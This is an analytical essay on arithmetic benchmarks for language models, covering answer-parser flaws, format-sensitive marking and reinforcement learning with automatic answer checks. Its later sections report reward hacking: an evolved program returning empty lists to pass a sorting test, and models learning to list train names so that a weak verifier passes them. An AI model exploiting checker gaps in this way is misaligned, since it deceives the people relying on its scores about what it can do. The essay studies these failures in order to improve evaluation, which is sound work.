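Comparing two integers has only one right answer, but comparing two numbers with decimal points can have more than one, depending on what the numbers represent. The decimal number 9.9 is greater than 9.11, because 0.90 is more than 0.11. But if they are software versions, 9.11 is later, because the 11th update to version 9 comes after the 9th. Numbered sections in a document are ordered the same way as versions.

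A model that answers "9.11" when asked which number is larger may have read the numbers as software versions and compared them correctly. Or it may have read them as decimals and made the mistake, also common among children, of treating the digits after the point as a whole number. The answer is the same either way, so it can't show which happened.

The score on a larger test can also mislead. Suppose each item asks which of two numbers is larger. Both have the same whole part, but one has a single digit after the point and the other has two, and neither has a zero right after the point. A model that reads them as version numbers will always choose the one with two digits. If the digits are random, its answers will match an answer key that treats the numbers as decimals about 54% of the time. The model is applying a fixed rule consistently, but its score is close to what it would get by guessing.

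Two changes to the items would help separate the possibilities. Writing 9.9 as 9.90 makes the decimal and version readings agree, so a model that fails on 9.9 but succeeds on 9.90 was probably treating the digits after the point as a whole number. If adding the word "decimal" to the question then removes the errors, the model can compare decimals and had probably taken the numbers for something else. If the errors continue, the problem is more likely the comparison itself.

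Srivastava and colleagues avoid these problems by using only integers in LLMThinkBench's comparison task, so the task can't test whether a model understands place value after the decimal point.

### Questions that have no answer

Both benchmarks are designed to remove questions that can't be answered. LLMThinkBench redraws the divisor if it is zero, and BeyondBench skips any problem its program can't solve. This makes marking simpler, but the tests never check whether a model can detect an impossible operation, so a model isn't penalized for answering every question with a number.

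In the mode task, the lists without repeats come closest to such a check. A model that answers "no number repeats, so there is no mode" has looked for repeats and drawn a sensible conclusion. Under LLMThinkBench's definition of the mode, this answer is wrong, and a model that copies the list without looking for repeats gets full marks.

To test whether a model recognizes questions with no answer, a test builder could include some divisions by zero and store "undefined" as the correct answer. These items would have to be a small share of the test, because a model that always answered "undefined" would get all of them right. The prompt should say that some questions may have no answer. Otherwise a model could reasonably take the request for a number as an instruction to produce one.

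People who write a test by hand will make some isolated mistakes in the answer key, each affecting one question. A program that generates a test doesn't make such mistakes, but a poor choice of convention affects every item to which it applies, which is about 77% of the items that ask for the mode. This kind of fault is easier to correct, because changing the generator or the marking rule corrects every item at once. Evaluators could look for these faults by checking the items on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the key.

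### One wording for each task

Srivastava and colleagues publish one prompt template for each LLMThinkBench task, and the templates differ in more than the operation. In the sum and sorting prompts, the list is on its own line after a colon. In the prompts for the largest and smallest numbers, it is in the middle of the text after "List =". The mean, median and mode prompts include a definition, and the comparison prompt includes the three permitted answers. The sorting prompt includes neither.

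Some of these additions are very useful, such as the median prompt's instruction to average the two middle numbers. All four list lengths are even, so every list has two middle numbers, and without the instruction a model might reasonably give the lower one, which would almost always be wrong.

But the differences also make tasks harder to compare. If a model scores higher on finding the largest number than on finding the sum, that task may be easier for it, or it may handle that prompt's layout better. Scores from a single template can't distinguish between these explanations.

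The reported margins of error also leave out the effect of wording. They are based on the variation between the three batches of items, which use the same template and differ only in their numbers. For a score of 80% on 3,000 items, the standard error from the random choice of numbers is about 0.7 points. If a small change to the template moved the score by 3 points, the result would be much less certain than that figure suggests, and adding more items with the same wording would not reduce this uncertainty.

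Generated tests are well suited to measuring the effect of wording. The program could put the same 1,000 lists into several templates that clearly mean the same thing, and the evaluator could report the average score and the range across templates. If the gap between two models' scores were smaller than the typical effect of changing the template, their ranking would depend partly on which template the builder chose.

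## How answers are extracted and marked

Models reply in free text, so the marking program has to pick out the answer before checking it, even when the question is clear and has only one right answer. Srivastava and colleagues found more than 50 answer formats in the replies of the 29 models they used to develop LLMThinkBench's parser, the part of the program that extracts answers. Some models put the number in a box, as the prompt requires. Others write "The answer is 47", print the number from a piece of code, or stop after the last line of working. The score reflects both the parser's mistakes and the model's.

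### Four places to look

The parser looks first for a box and, if there are several, takes the last one. Next it looks for a phrase such as "answer is" or "final answer" and takes what follows. It then searches any code blocks, backwards from the end, for the last value that the code prints or returns. If all these steps fail, it collects the numbers in the last lines of the reply.

Each candidate answer also has to pass a check for its task. A count can't exceed the length of the list, a maximum has to appear in the list, and a comparison has to be one of the three permitted relations, in words or symbols.

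Srivastava and colleagues describe this procedure in prose and as a printed algorithm, and the two versions differ. In the algorithm, the parser chooses one place and doesn't try another, so if the reply has a box whose content fails the check, the parser returns no answer. In the prose, the parser moves on to the next place when a candidate fails, which is known as fall-through.

The checks in the algorithm also differ from those described in the prose. The algorithm's check receives only the candidate answer and the type of task, so it can test whether the candidate is a number but not whether it is correct. Some of the checks in the prose use the correct result.

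Readers can tell which version produced the scores only from the code of the benchmark's own tasks. Srivastava and colleagues give a sample task on the package's PyPI page for users who want to write their own, but its parser matches neither description. It takes the first box, not the last, and if there is no box, it takes any text in square brackets. If a reply began by repeating the instruction to write `\boxed{answer}`, the parser would extract the word "answer" and the reply would score zero. If a reply had no box but repeated the list in square brackets, the sample would record that the model had followed the format. The sample is only a template, but a test built on it could score the same replies differently from the benchmark.

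The parser has also changed. The release notes for version 0.1.4 list "major improvements to parsing robustness", so scores from earlier and later versions may not be comparable unless someone runs the new parser on the old replies.

### The check on 500 replies

To validate the parser, Srivastava and colleagues checked 500 replies by hand. The table gives their results for each place the parser searches for an answer. A false positive is a reply from which the parser extracted the wrong answer.

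| Source of the answer | Share of replies | Success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 68.4% | 94.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer phrase | 22.3% | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| Code block | 5.1% | 85.3% | 2.4% |
| Last lines | 4.2% | 72.1% | 8.7% |
| Whole parser | 100% | 98.7% | 0.9% |

They count a success when the extracted answer matches the "ground truth". This presumably means the answer a human reader finds in the reply, rather than the correct answer to the item, because no model in the main table is right much more than 90% of the time.

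The overall figure is higher than any of the four it should summarise. Weighting each success rate by its share of replies gives

0.684 × 94.2 + 0.223 × 88.7 + 0.051 × 85.3 + 0.042 × 72.1 = 91.6

Fall-through might explain the difference, since the parser could fail to extract an answer from the box but still find one at the answer phrase. If the parser tried all the later places whenever one yielded nothing, and each worked as well on these leftover replies as on its usual ones, overall success would be about 97.7%. This estimate is generous, because the leftover replies are probably harder to read and few of them are likely to contain a code block.

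So fall-through could account for most of the gap but probably not all of it. It would also raise the false positive rate from a weighted average of 1.1% to about 1.3%, further from the reported 0.9%. The overall figures and the figures for each place may therefore come from different counts. Still, 98.7% fits the prose, which includes fall-through, much better than it fits the algorithm, which should give about 91.6%.

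Other details suggest that the figures don't all come from a simple count of 500 replies. 98.7% of 500 is 493.5. The researchers used a stratified sample, drawn separately from different tasks and model families, and reweighting those groups could explain the fraction. Srivastava and colleagues also divide the failures into contradictory answers (47%), answers buried in very long replies (31%) and broken output such as one character repeated endlessly (22%). Those three percentages require at least 32 failures, but a failure rate of 1.3% gives only six or seven in 500 replies.

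They report the same 98.7% for 2.1 million replies, too many to check by hand, so the figure is presumably the share of replies from which the parser extracted anything. That is little evidence that it extracted the answer the model gave.

The figures for the last lines are the least certain because they come from only 21 replies (4.2% of 500). A success rate of 72% in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 86%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a model that nearly always uses the box, but it matters more for the smallest Llama model, which follows the required format only 47% of the time and so depends heavily on the less reliable rules.

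### Extraction is only part of marking

Even when a parser reads a correct answer properly, the program can mark it wrong, for example because it has too few decimal places. Srivastava and colleagues classify a correct answer in the wrong format as a format error, and report that these make up 31% of the errors of standard models (those without extra training in reasoning). At that rate, a standard model that scores 70% would have answered about another 9% of the questions correctly without getting credit.

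That is hard to reconcile with a parser that fails on 1.3% of replies, unless most of the loss happens after extraction, when the program compares the answer with the key. The check on 500 replies would not detect such losses, because it tested only whether the parser found the answer. A better check would have people mark the replies from start to finish, then compare their marks with the program's.

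### When the parser knows the right answer

According to the prose description, the parser accepts a candidate answer to a division item only if it is within a set tolerance of the true quotient. It accepts a sorted list only if the list contains the same numbers as the input in the correct order, and a mode only if it is a value that occurs most often. A wrong answer to any of these three tasks therefore can't pass the check, and the parser continues until it finds a right answer or has searched every location it covers.

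Suppose a model is asked to divide 846 by 18 and correctly writes "the answer is 47". It then checks this by multiplying 47 by 18, but gets 828 instead of 846, so it raises its answer by one and ends its reply with 48 in the box.

A human marker would mark this reply wrong because the model's final answer is 48. The program also marks it wrong under the printed algorithm, because 48 is a valid number and the parser passes it on for comparison with the key. Under the prose description, 48 fails the check because it is too far from 47. The parser then moves on to the phrase "the answer is", finds 47 and returns it, and the program marks the reply correct.

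Srivastava and colleagues call a parser sound if any answer it returns is the one the model intended. Returning 47 here breaks that condition, and the score no longer measures whether the model can tell its right answer from its wrong one, which is a large part of calculating reliably.

Leniency has some merit for copying mistakes. If a model sorts 64 numbers correctly and then omits one from the boxed answer, it has still done the sorting. But the parser can't distinguish this from a case where the model wrote several lists and chose the wrong one.

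How much extraction that uses the answer key raises scores depends on how often a reply gives a wrong final answer but contains the right one elsewhere. This is probably rare in short replies but may be more common in long ones, where a model proposes, rejects and revises answers. When Srivastava and colleagues classified long replies by hand, self-contradiction was the main pattern in 34% of those from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, compared with 3% of those from the standard Phi-4. Using the key could therefore favour reasoning models over standard ones, although many of the contradictory replies end with the right answer.

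It would be simple to separate extraction from marking. The parser should choose an answer without access to the answer key, and the program should then compare that answer with the key. An evaluator could test an existing parser by giving it false keys. If the extracted answers change, the parser has been using the key to find them.

### Right answers that the rules reject

Other checks can reject correct answers. Replies often repeat numbers from the question, and the parser could extract one of these instead of the answer. To prevent this, the prose rules reject any sum, product, mean or median that equals a number in the list.

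A correct answer sometimes equals a number in the list. A sum equals one of the numbers if the others add up to zero, and a product is zero whenever the list contains a zero. In the standard settings, this happens for about 0.4% of sums, 0.3% of products and 0.05% of means.

For the median, the effect depends on whether the list has an even or odd number of elements. In an even list the median is halfway between the two middle numbers, so it equals a number in the list only when those two are the same. If a list has n numbers drawn from M possible values, the chance of this is roughly

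n / (2M)

With 2,001 possible values, that is 0.2% for lists of 8 and 1.6% for lists of 64. The rule does almost no harm in the standard test, where every list length is even.

When a list has an odd number of entries, the median is always one of them, so the rule rejects every correct answer. Srivastava and colleagues give 385 as the correct median of 34, 116, 209, 385, 508, 516 and 827, but their printed rule would reject it. Either the program doesn't apply the rule as printed or it didn't mark this example.

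If the program does apply the printed rule, every model would score zero on the median when the list length is set to 7, however well it calculated. The parser might even skip the correct 385 in the box and return another number from the working.

The rule makes sense for the last lines of a reply, where the parser has few other clues to which number is the answer. It makes much less sense for a boxed number, because the model has already marked that number as its answer. Applying the rule only to the last lines would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the harm.

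### Replies with no readable answer

Suppose a model answers 100 items and the program marks 60 replies right, 25 wrong and 15 unreadable. If the unreadable replies count as wrong, the model scores 60%. If the evaluator leaves them out, it scores 60 out of 85, or 71%.

Leaving out the unreadable replies assumes that the model was right as often in those as in the others. If a human reader could recover all 15 answers, the score could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. The lower end is more likely if the unreadable replies come mainly from long lists, where the model tends to make more mistakes.

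Srivastava and colleagues say they exclude unreadable replies from accuracy because these failures "represent genuine model issues rather than parser limitations". This is a better reason to count them as wrong. It would be unfair to penalise the model if the parser were at fault, but a model that repeats one character until it runs out of space has failed to answer the question.

Other parts of the paper suggest that the program counted unreadable replies as wrong. The formula for accuracy divides the number of correct answers by the number of items, without leaving out those with unreadable replies. The printed algorithm keeps a running total of replies for each task. This total must go up for every reply, because if it went up only for correct ones, every model would score 100%.

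The published scores also rule out combining exclusion with the checks described in the prose, unless the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with compressed weights failed every division or every sorting item. Under those checks, a wrong quotient or a wrongly sorted list would count as unreadable, so exclusion would remove it from the score. Any model that got at least one division and one sorting item right would then score 100% on both tasks, which would make its average over 14 tasks at least 14.3%. The Qwen2.5 model averages 12.8%.

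Counting unreadable replies as wrong or leaving them out makes little difference when there are few of them. If 1.3% are unreadable, leaving them out raises a score of 80% to 81%. But some models ignore the required format far more often. The last column of the table below divides each model's accuracy by the share of its replies in the required format. This gives an upper limit on its accuracy in those replies, because some correct answers may have been in other formats.

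| Model | Accuracy | In the required format | Upper limit on accuracy in those replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.3% | 47.2% | 34% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 16.7% | 69.0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 21.3% | 77.6% | 27% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 86.5% | 99.3% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 84.1% | 93.1% | 90% |

The Llama model has the lowest accuracy of the three small models but the highest upper limit on accuracy among answers that followed the instructions. If all its correct answers were in the required format, it was right more often than the other two on such answers, and its low rank might reflect poor formatting more than poor arithmetic.

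There is a similar doubt about a finding on model size, because the averages for the two Qwen3 models can't show which is better at arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues were surprised that the 32-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 14-billion one, and suggest that larger models may overfit to complex patterns at the expense of basic operations. But the larger model's accuracy is only 2.4 points lower, while its rate of following the format is 6.2 points lower. Among its correctly formatted replies, between 83% and 90% were right, depending on how many of its other replies also received marks. For the smaller model, the range is 86% to 87%, which falls within the larger model's range.

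### Two scores for Gemini-2.5-flash

The paper's largest discrepancy is between Gemini-2.5-flash's score of 55.18% in the main table and its score of 92% with thinking disabled. The second score comes from a study of thinking budgets, which limit how much a model can reason before it replies. Srivastava and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The thinking setting probably isn't the cause, because the model scored 92% or 93% at every setting in the budget study, including the one that left the amount of thinking up to the model.

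Formatting accounts for much of the gap between the two runs, but not all of it. In the main run, 63.49% of the replies followed the format, and at most 87% of those were right, assuming no other reply earned a mark. In the later run, 95% followed the format, and at least 91% of those were right, assuming every other reply earned a mark. A smaller share of the formatted replies was therefore right in the main run.

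Replies that were empty or stopped before the answer would lower both accuracy and formatting scores. They would also explain why replies averaged only 186 tokens in the main run, compared with 389 in the later one. Failed requests to Google's servers or a limit on output length could have caused such replies, although Srivastava and colleagues say they allowed each model its maximum length.

Gemini-2.5-Pro shows a milder version of the same pattern in the budget study. Between the smallest budget and a budget of 12,979 tokens, its accuracy falls from 90% to 71%, its formatting rate from 87% to 74%, and its average reply from 306 tokens to 245. Accuracy and length both fall by about a fifth, as they would if about a fifth of the replies were empty. Srivastava and colleagues instead suggest a threshold effect in how the model allocates its thinking.

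Counting how many of the raw replies were empty or incomplete would settle the matter quickly. Until then, the 55% is weak evidence about how well Gemini-2.5-flash does arithmetic. In the main table, it scores below a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, but the later figure would put it above GPT-4.1-mini, the best model in that table.

### Strict and lenient marking

Other benchmarks have had the same problem. The published scores for MedVision, a benchmark in which models take measurements from medical images, count an answer only if it appears between a pair of answer tags. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* notes that a model gets no credit if it measures correctly but puts its answer in a box or after the word "Answer" in bold.

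A model that has learned to box its answers therefore has an advantage on LLMThinkBench and a disadvantage on MedVision, regardless of its other abilities. Developers who train models to satisfy an automatic checker may unintentionally teach such habits.

MedVision addresses this by using another language model to read every reply a second time, solely to find the answer wherever it appears. This produces a strict score and a lenient one, and the gap between them indicates how much of a model's apparent failure was due to formatting. The gap can be very large, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B in the small-model study by Srivastava, Cao and Wang.

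Using a second model to extract answers is also risky, especially for elementary operations, because a model asked to find the sum in a confused reply can easily do the addition itself and report the right total. That would be another way of letting the correct answer influence the extraction. Srivastava and colleagues avoid language models as judges because they are expensive and, in their view, don't generalise well across tasks. Their parser takes about 2 milliseconds per reply and always gives the same result for the same reply.

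Insisting on a format is also reasonable. The instruction is short and explicit, and anyone who passes a model's output to another program needs the model to follow it. Many weak models can follow it. Mistral-7B, for instance, uses the required format in 96% of its replies, though it gets only 28% of the answers right.

Requiring a box also commits the model to one answer. Contradictory answers were the most common cause of parsing failures, and a lenient marker who accepted any correct number in the reply would reward a model for listing several possibilities. This is a strong reason to require a final answer, but a weaker reason to require a particular notation, since "The final answer is 47" commits the model just as clearly as a box does.

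The main objection to strict marking is that it combines two abilities in one number. If a model adds correctly but leaves out the box around its answer, a zero is a fair mark for following instructions but a misleading one for addition. The problem is worse when the score is used as evidence about reasoning, because omitting a box has little to do with reasoning in any usual sense.

Requiring a particular answer format may also change how well the model calculates. Srivastava and colleagues tried three prompts that all required a box, two of which also told the model to leave out any explanation. Compared with the standard prompt, the tersest one lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for Phi-4, 3.1 for o3-mini and 3.9 for Phi-4-reasoning. Because all three prompts required a box, these results show the effect of asking for brevity but not the effect of the box. An evaluator could measure the effect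 of the box by giving the same items with and without the instruction to use one and having people read both sets of replies.

Results from an arithmetic test would be most informative if they gave three figures for each task: the share of replies with the right answer in the required format, the share with the right final answer in any format, and the share with no clear final answer. The first is relevant to someone building software around the model, and the second better measures whether the model can do the operation. LLMThinkBench can already save the raw replies, so its builders could calculate all three for past runs without querying any model again.

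## What happens when models are trained against automatic answer checks

When an automatic check wrongly accepts certain replies, a model that already tends to give them scores higher by accident. For instance, a model that habitually copies out lists scores well on LLMThinkBench's mode task. A model can also learn to exploit the flaw if its scores determine which replies training makes more likely. Without such training, the gain stays about as large as the original habit allows, but training can increase it until most replies exploit the flaw.

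### A sorting check that an empty list passes

One of the clearest cases is older than today's language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use simulated evolution to solve problems. One story is about GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by changing it, keeping the versions that pass the most tests, and changing those again. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

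A complete check needs two conditions. If the output is y₁, y₂, …, yₘ, they are:

1. Order: y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₘ.
2. Same items, same counts: every value appears in the output exactly as often as in the input.

The table applies them to several outputs for the input 7, 3, 7, 1.

| Output | In order | Same items, same counts |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 7 | yes | no |
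| 1, 1, 3, 7 | yes | no |
| 7, 3, 7, 1 | no | yes |
| 1, 3, 7, 7 | yes | yes |

Only one list can meet both conditions, because a given collection of numbers has only one ascending order. If the check tests only for order, any ordered list passes, even one with unrelated numbers. If it tests only that the numbers match the input, a model can pass by copying the input. Weaker versions of the matching test also let wrong answers pass. The output 1, 1, 3, 7 has the right length and the same three distinct values as the input, but it has an extra 1 and is missing a 7.

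A sorting test that checks only order will accept an empty list, but a language model taking the test would seldom give that answer. GenProg found this gap because it made many attempts and got a score for each. Much of the training of reasoning models now works in a similar way.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards those it marks as right. A popular version, called group relative policy optimization, has these steps:

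1. The model writes a group of replies to one question, often 8 or 16. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A checker extracts the answer from each reply and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program works out how each reply did relative to its group:

   A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens more likely in replies where A is positive and less likely where it is negative. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, before the model writes new replies.
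5. The process repeats with other questions, usually for hundreds of steps.

Suppose two of eight replies are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A is a reply's reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so it is 1.73 for the right replies and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight get the same reward, A is 0 for every reply and the model learns nothing from the question.

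Every token in a reply gets the same A, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as careful reasoning. In LLMThinkBench's mode items, every number in a list with no repeats counts as a mode, so copying the list would be rewarded as much as counting. On lists with a repeat, training would reward counting, but only when at least one reply in the group had counted correctly. If a model counts correctly in 1% of its replies, a group of eight includes such a reply about 8% of the time. The model would therefore probably learn to copy before it learned to count.

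### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's score rises after this kind of training because its answers were marked correctly. They replaced the correct marks with worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for 300 steps under each of several rewards. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

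| Reward | Replies that earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | those that matched the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | those that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | those that matched a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | half of all replies, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | any reply with something in a box | 13.8 |

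Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, even though they carry no information about mathematics. The effect depended heavily on the model. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under random and incorrect rewards.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened habits the Qwen model already had. Before training, 65% of its replies included Python code, although it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of those replies and 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of replies with code to about 95%. If the accuracy of each kind of reply had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, less than half of the gain. Shao and colleagues describe the code habit as a case study, not a complete explanation.

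Changing the prompt also produced some of the gain, without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each reply with a sentence about using Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% improvement over the default prompt from adding text unrelated to the questions. The starting score therefore understates what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which puts some solved examples in the prompt and requires no training.

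It is less clear how random rewards strengthen a habit, since they favour each kind of reply as often as they penalise it. Shao and colleagues suggest the cause is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never restricts its rise. Random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model already does often. In their experiments, the gains became erratic when they switched clipping off.

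*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite. The same Qwen model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The paper also describes a critique by Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to quirks of the training method and the evaluation, and whose own runs with random rewards did not consistently improve performance. Researchers have not settled on the mechanism, but they agree more about what the gains mean. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues keep the clipping explanation and say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

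### The same training on generated arithmetic

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished questions. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data, the rewards for anything other than correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

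If random rewards mainly help a model retrieve stored answers, they should help little on questions the model has never seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a generator that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They trained the model separately on 5-step and 10-step expressions, using 700 of each for training and 300 for testing.

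Performance rose steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Performance collapsed with inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination.

Their measure of success was more forgiving than the exact marking in LLMThinkBench. Many of the answers are long decimals, which the model almost never matched exactly, so Wu and colleagues graded each reply by its distance from the true value. For an answer a and a true value b, the reward is

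r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This rule has a gap of its own. One of the paper's 5-step examples is 45² minus a complicated fraction plus 81², and its value is 8586.000365. The two squares alone add up to 8586, so a model that ignored the fraction would get a reward of 0.9998. Most expressions may not have a term this small, and the same rule applied to every version of the training, so the comparison between rewards still holds. But a rising reward shows that the answers got closer, which isn't quite the same as showing that the model carried out every operation.

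MATH-500 and bare arithmetic expressions differ in more than contamination. Competition problems leave the model a choice of method, so a better habit, such as writing code, can raise the score. In a bare expression, the method is given and the difficulty lies in the calculation, so a change of habit would help little. Random rewards could therefore raise scores on MATH-500 but not on bare expressions, even if the model had never seen a MATH-500 problem.

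Chen and colleagues dispute that contamination is the whole explanation, because they found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen-Math family. With clipping off, a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's replies rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though the run broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping on. However, they acknowledge that both the Llama base and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so contamination could still explain these gains. Their better evidence is that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may be contaminated too, failed to make similar gains, which suggests that contamination isn't sufficient.

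They propose that random rewards do less damage to models that are usually right. If n replies in a group of G are right, correct marking gives those replies a combined reward, measured from the group mean, of

n(G − n) / G

and random marking loses exactly this much on average. For 16 replies, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is always the whole of the useful signal, so the right replies get no net push. The formula may explain why a strong model's scores stay steady under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they would improve.

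### When training teaches a shortcut

Random marks don't consistently favour any kind of wrong answer, but a gap in a checker lets the same kind through every time, so training can reinforce it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) measured this with a rule-finding task. The model gets descriptions of several trains and their cars, along with each train's direction of travel, and has to find a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

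A simple checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the question and checks whether it gives the correct directions. A reply that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no general rule. Helff and colleagues' stricter checker renames every train and car before applying the rule, so a list of the old names fails but a rule about red cars still works.

Researchers trained two otherwise identical copies of OLMo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with a simple answer checker and the other with a stricter one. For the copy trained with the simple checker, rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the simple check's reward kept climbing while the stricter one's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that training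 can teach a model to exploit what a simple checker misses, although it comes from one model and one kind of task.

Training doesn't always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model to write short Python programs. One version earned rewards by passing each task's original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a different set of about 105. The weaker tests let many faulty programs through and raised the measured reward by 8.4 points. But after 400 training steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 on the difference.

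The untrained model already wrote the same faulty programs that training later rewarded, and their share settled at its long-run level within the first few training steps. Of 2,821 replies that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, Zhang judged about 48% to be truly wrong. This is close to a pure case of accidental benefit, even though it happened during training.

The two results are compatible if models learn a trick only when it works on many questions. Listing the trains by name works on every rule-finding task, so each success reinforces it. In the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no shared trick to learn. The difference in model size may also have contributed.

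Zhang cites work on arithmetic that fits this explanation. Egashira and colleagues added marking errors to arithmetic training. When the checker consistently accepted certain wrong answers, training stalled or collapsed. Which of these happened depended more on the pattern of the errors than on how common they were. Plesner and colleagues found that random marking error rates of up to 15% do little harm to training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also reports a language model whose reward from the checker rose during training while its share of correct answers fell.

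On this account, a few wrong entries in an answer key would do little harm in training, but LLMThinkBench's mode task would be risky because a model can pass most of its items by copying the list. A parser that searches a reply for the right answer would also be risky, since it could reward a habit of mentioning several candidates. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the checker on a wide range of deliberately faulty replies before training, to find such faults. The six outputs in the table above would be a good start for a sorting checker.

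### Shortcuts in ordinary tests

In an ordinary test the model gets no feedback from the checker, so it can't discover a gap in the check by trial and error and can exploit one only through a habit it already has. Helff and colleagues also ran their rule-finding task this way, giving each model one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks. They counted a reply as a shortcut if it passed the simple check but failed the stricter one.

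GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave 368 shortcut replies, almost three quarters of the total across all models. It found a valid rule on only 3% of the hardest 250 tasks, but would have scored about 77% under the simple checker. The full GPT-5 found a valid rule on 50% of those tasks and used a shortcut on one. The simple checker would therefore have ranked the small model well above the large one.

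Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from GPT-4o or the other models they classed as trained without verifiable rewards. Many of these models also failed nearly all the hardest tasks, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the shortcuts. But the link with training is weaker here than in the controlled experiment, because OpenAI's training methods are presumed and two OLMo-3 models trained with verifiable rewards gave no shortcuts either. In the closest comparison, OLMo-3 32B gave no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, gave 13.

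For the same reason, a high score on LLMThinkBench's mode task would not show that training had taught a model to copy lists. An evaluator would need to compare the model's replies before and after reinforcement learning on items where copying is wrong. If the share of copied lists rose sharply, the training would be the likely cause. If the share was already high before training, the model was probably benefiting by accident from a habit it already had.

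### Whether the training teaches a wider skill

Generated tasks are also useful for training because new questions are plentiful and a careful builder can make the rewards almost always correct. A model that learned to keep track of its place in a long calculation could use that ability in any problem that requires one.

Wu and colleagues' experiment supports part of this view. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on expressions it hadn't trained on, while otherwise identical training with random rewards did not, so the model must have learned more than the answers to 700 questions. After training, it also scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the training extended the model's skill at single steps to longer calculations.

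Beating the best of 16 attempts is demanding, but it doesn't prove that the ability is new. If the untrained model gets a calculation right in 2% of its replies, 16 attempts will contain a right one only 28% of the time. Training could raise the score a great deal by making those rare successes common, which would still be a useful improvement in reliability. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct failed to beat its own best of 16 even with correct rewards, so the benefit also depends on what the model can do before training.

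The test expressions came from the same generator as the training expressions and had the same number of steps, so the result is good evidence that practice carries over to new items of the same kind. It does not show whether practice on arithmetic helps with other problems. Wu and colleagues list Reasoning Gym, a collection of environments for this kind of training, among several datasets that others have found to improve mathematics scores, but they give no figures for it. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME questions, which suggests some transfer to unseen problems, but their training questions were general mathematics problems, not generated sums.

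A direct test would train three copies of a model on sums and sorting, rewarding one for correct answers, one at random and one for format alone. Researchers would then give recent word problems from an unrelated source to all three copies and to the original model with its best prompt. If the copy rewarded for correct answers did clearly better than the others, practice on sums and sorting would have taught it something that carries over to word problems.

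## What models compute internally when they add, compare and count

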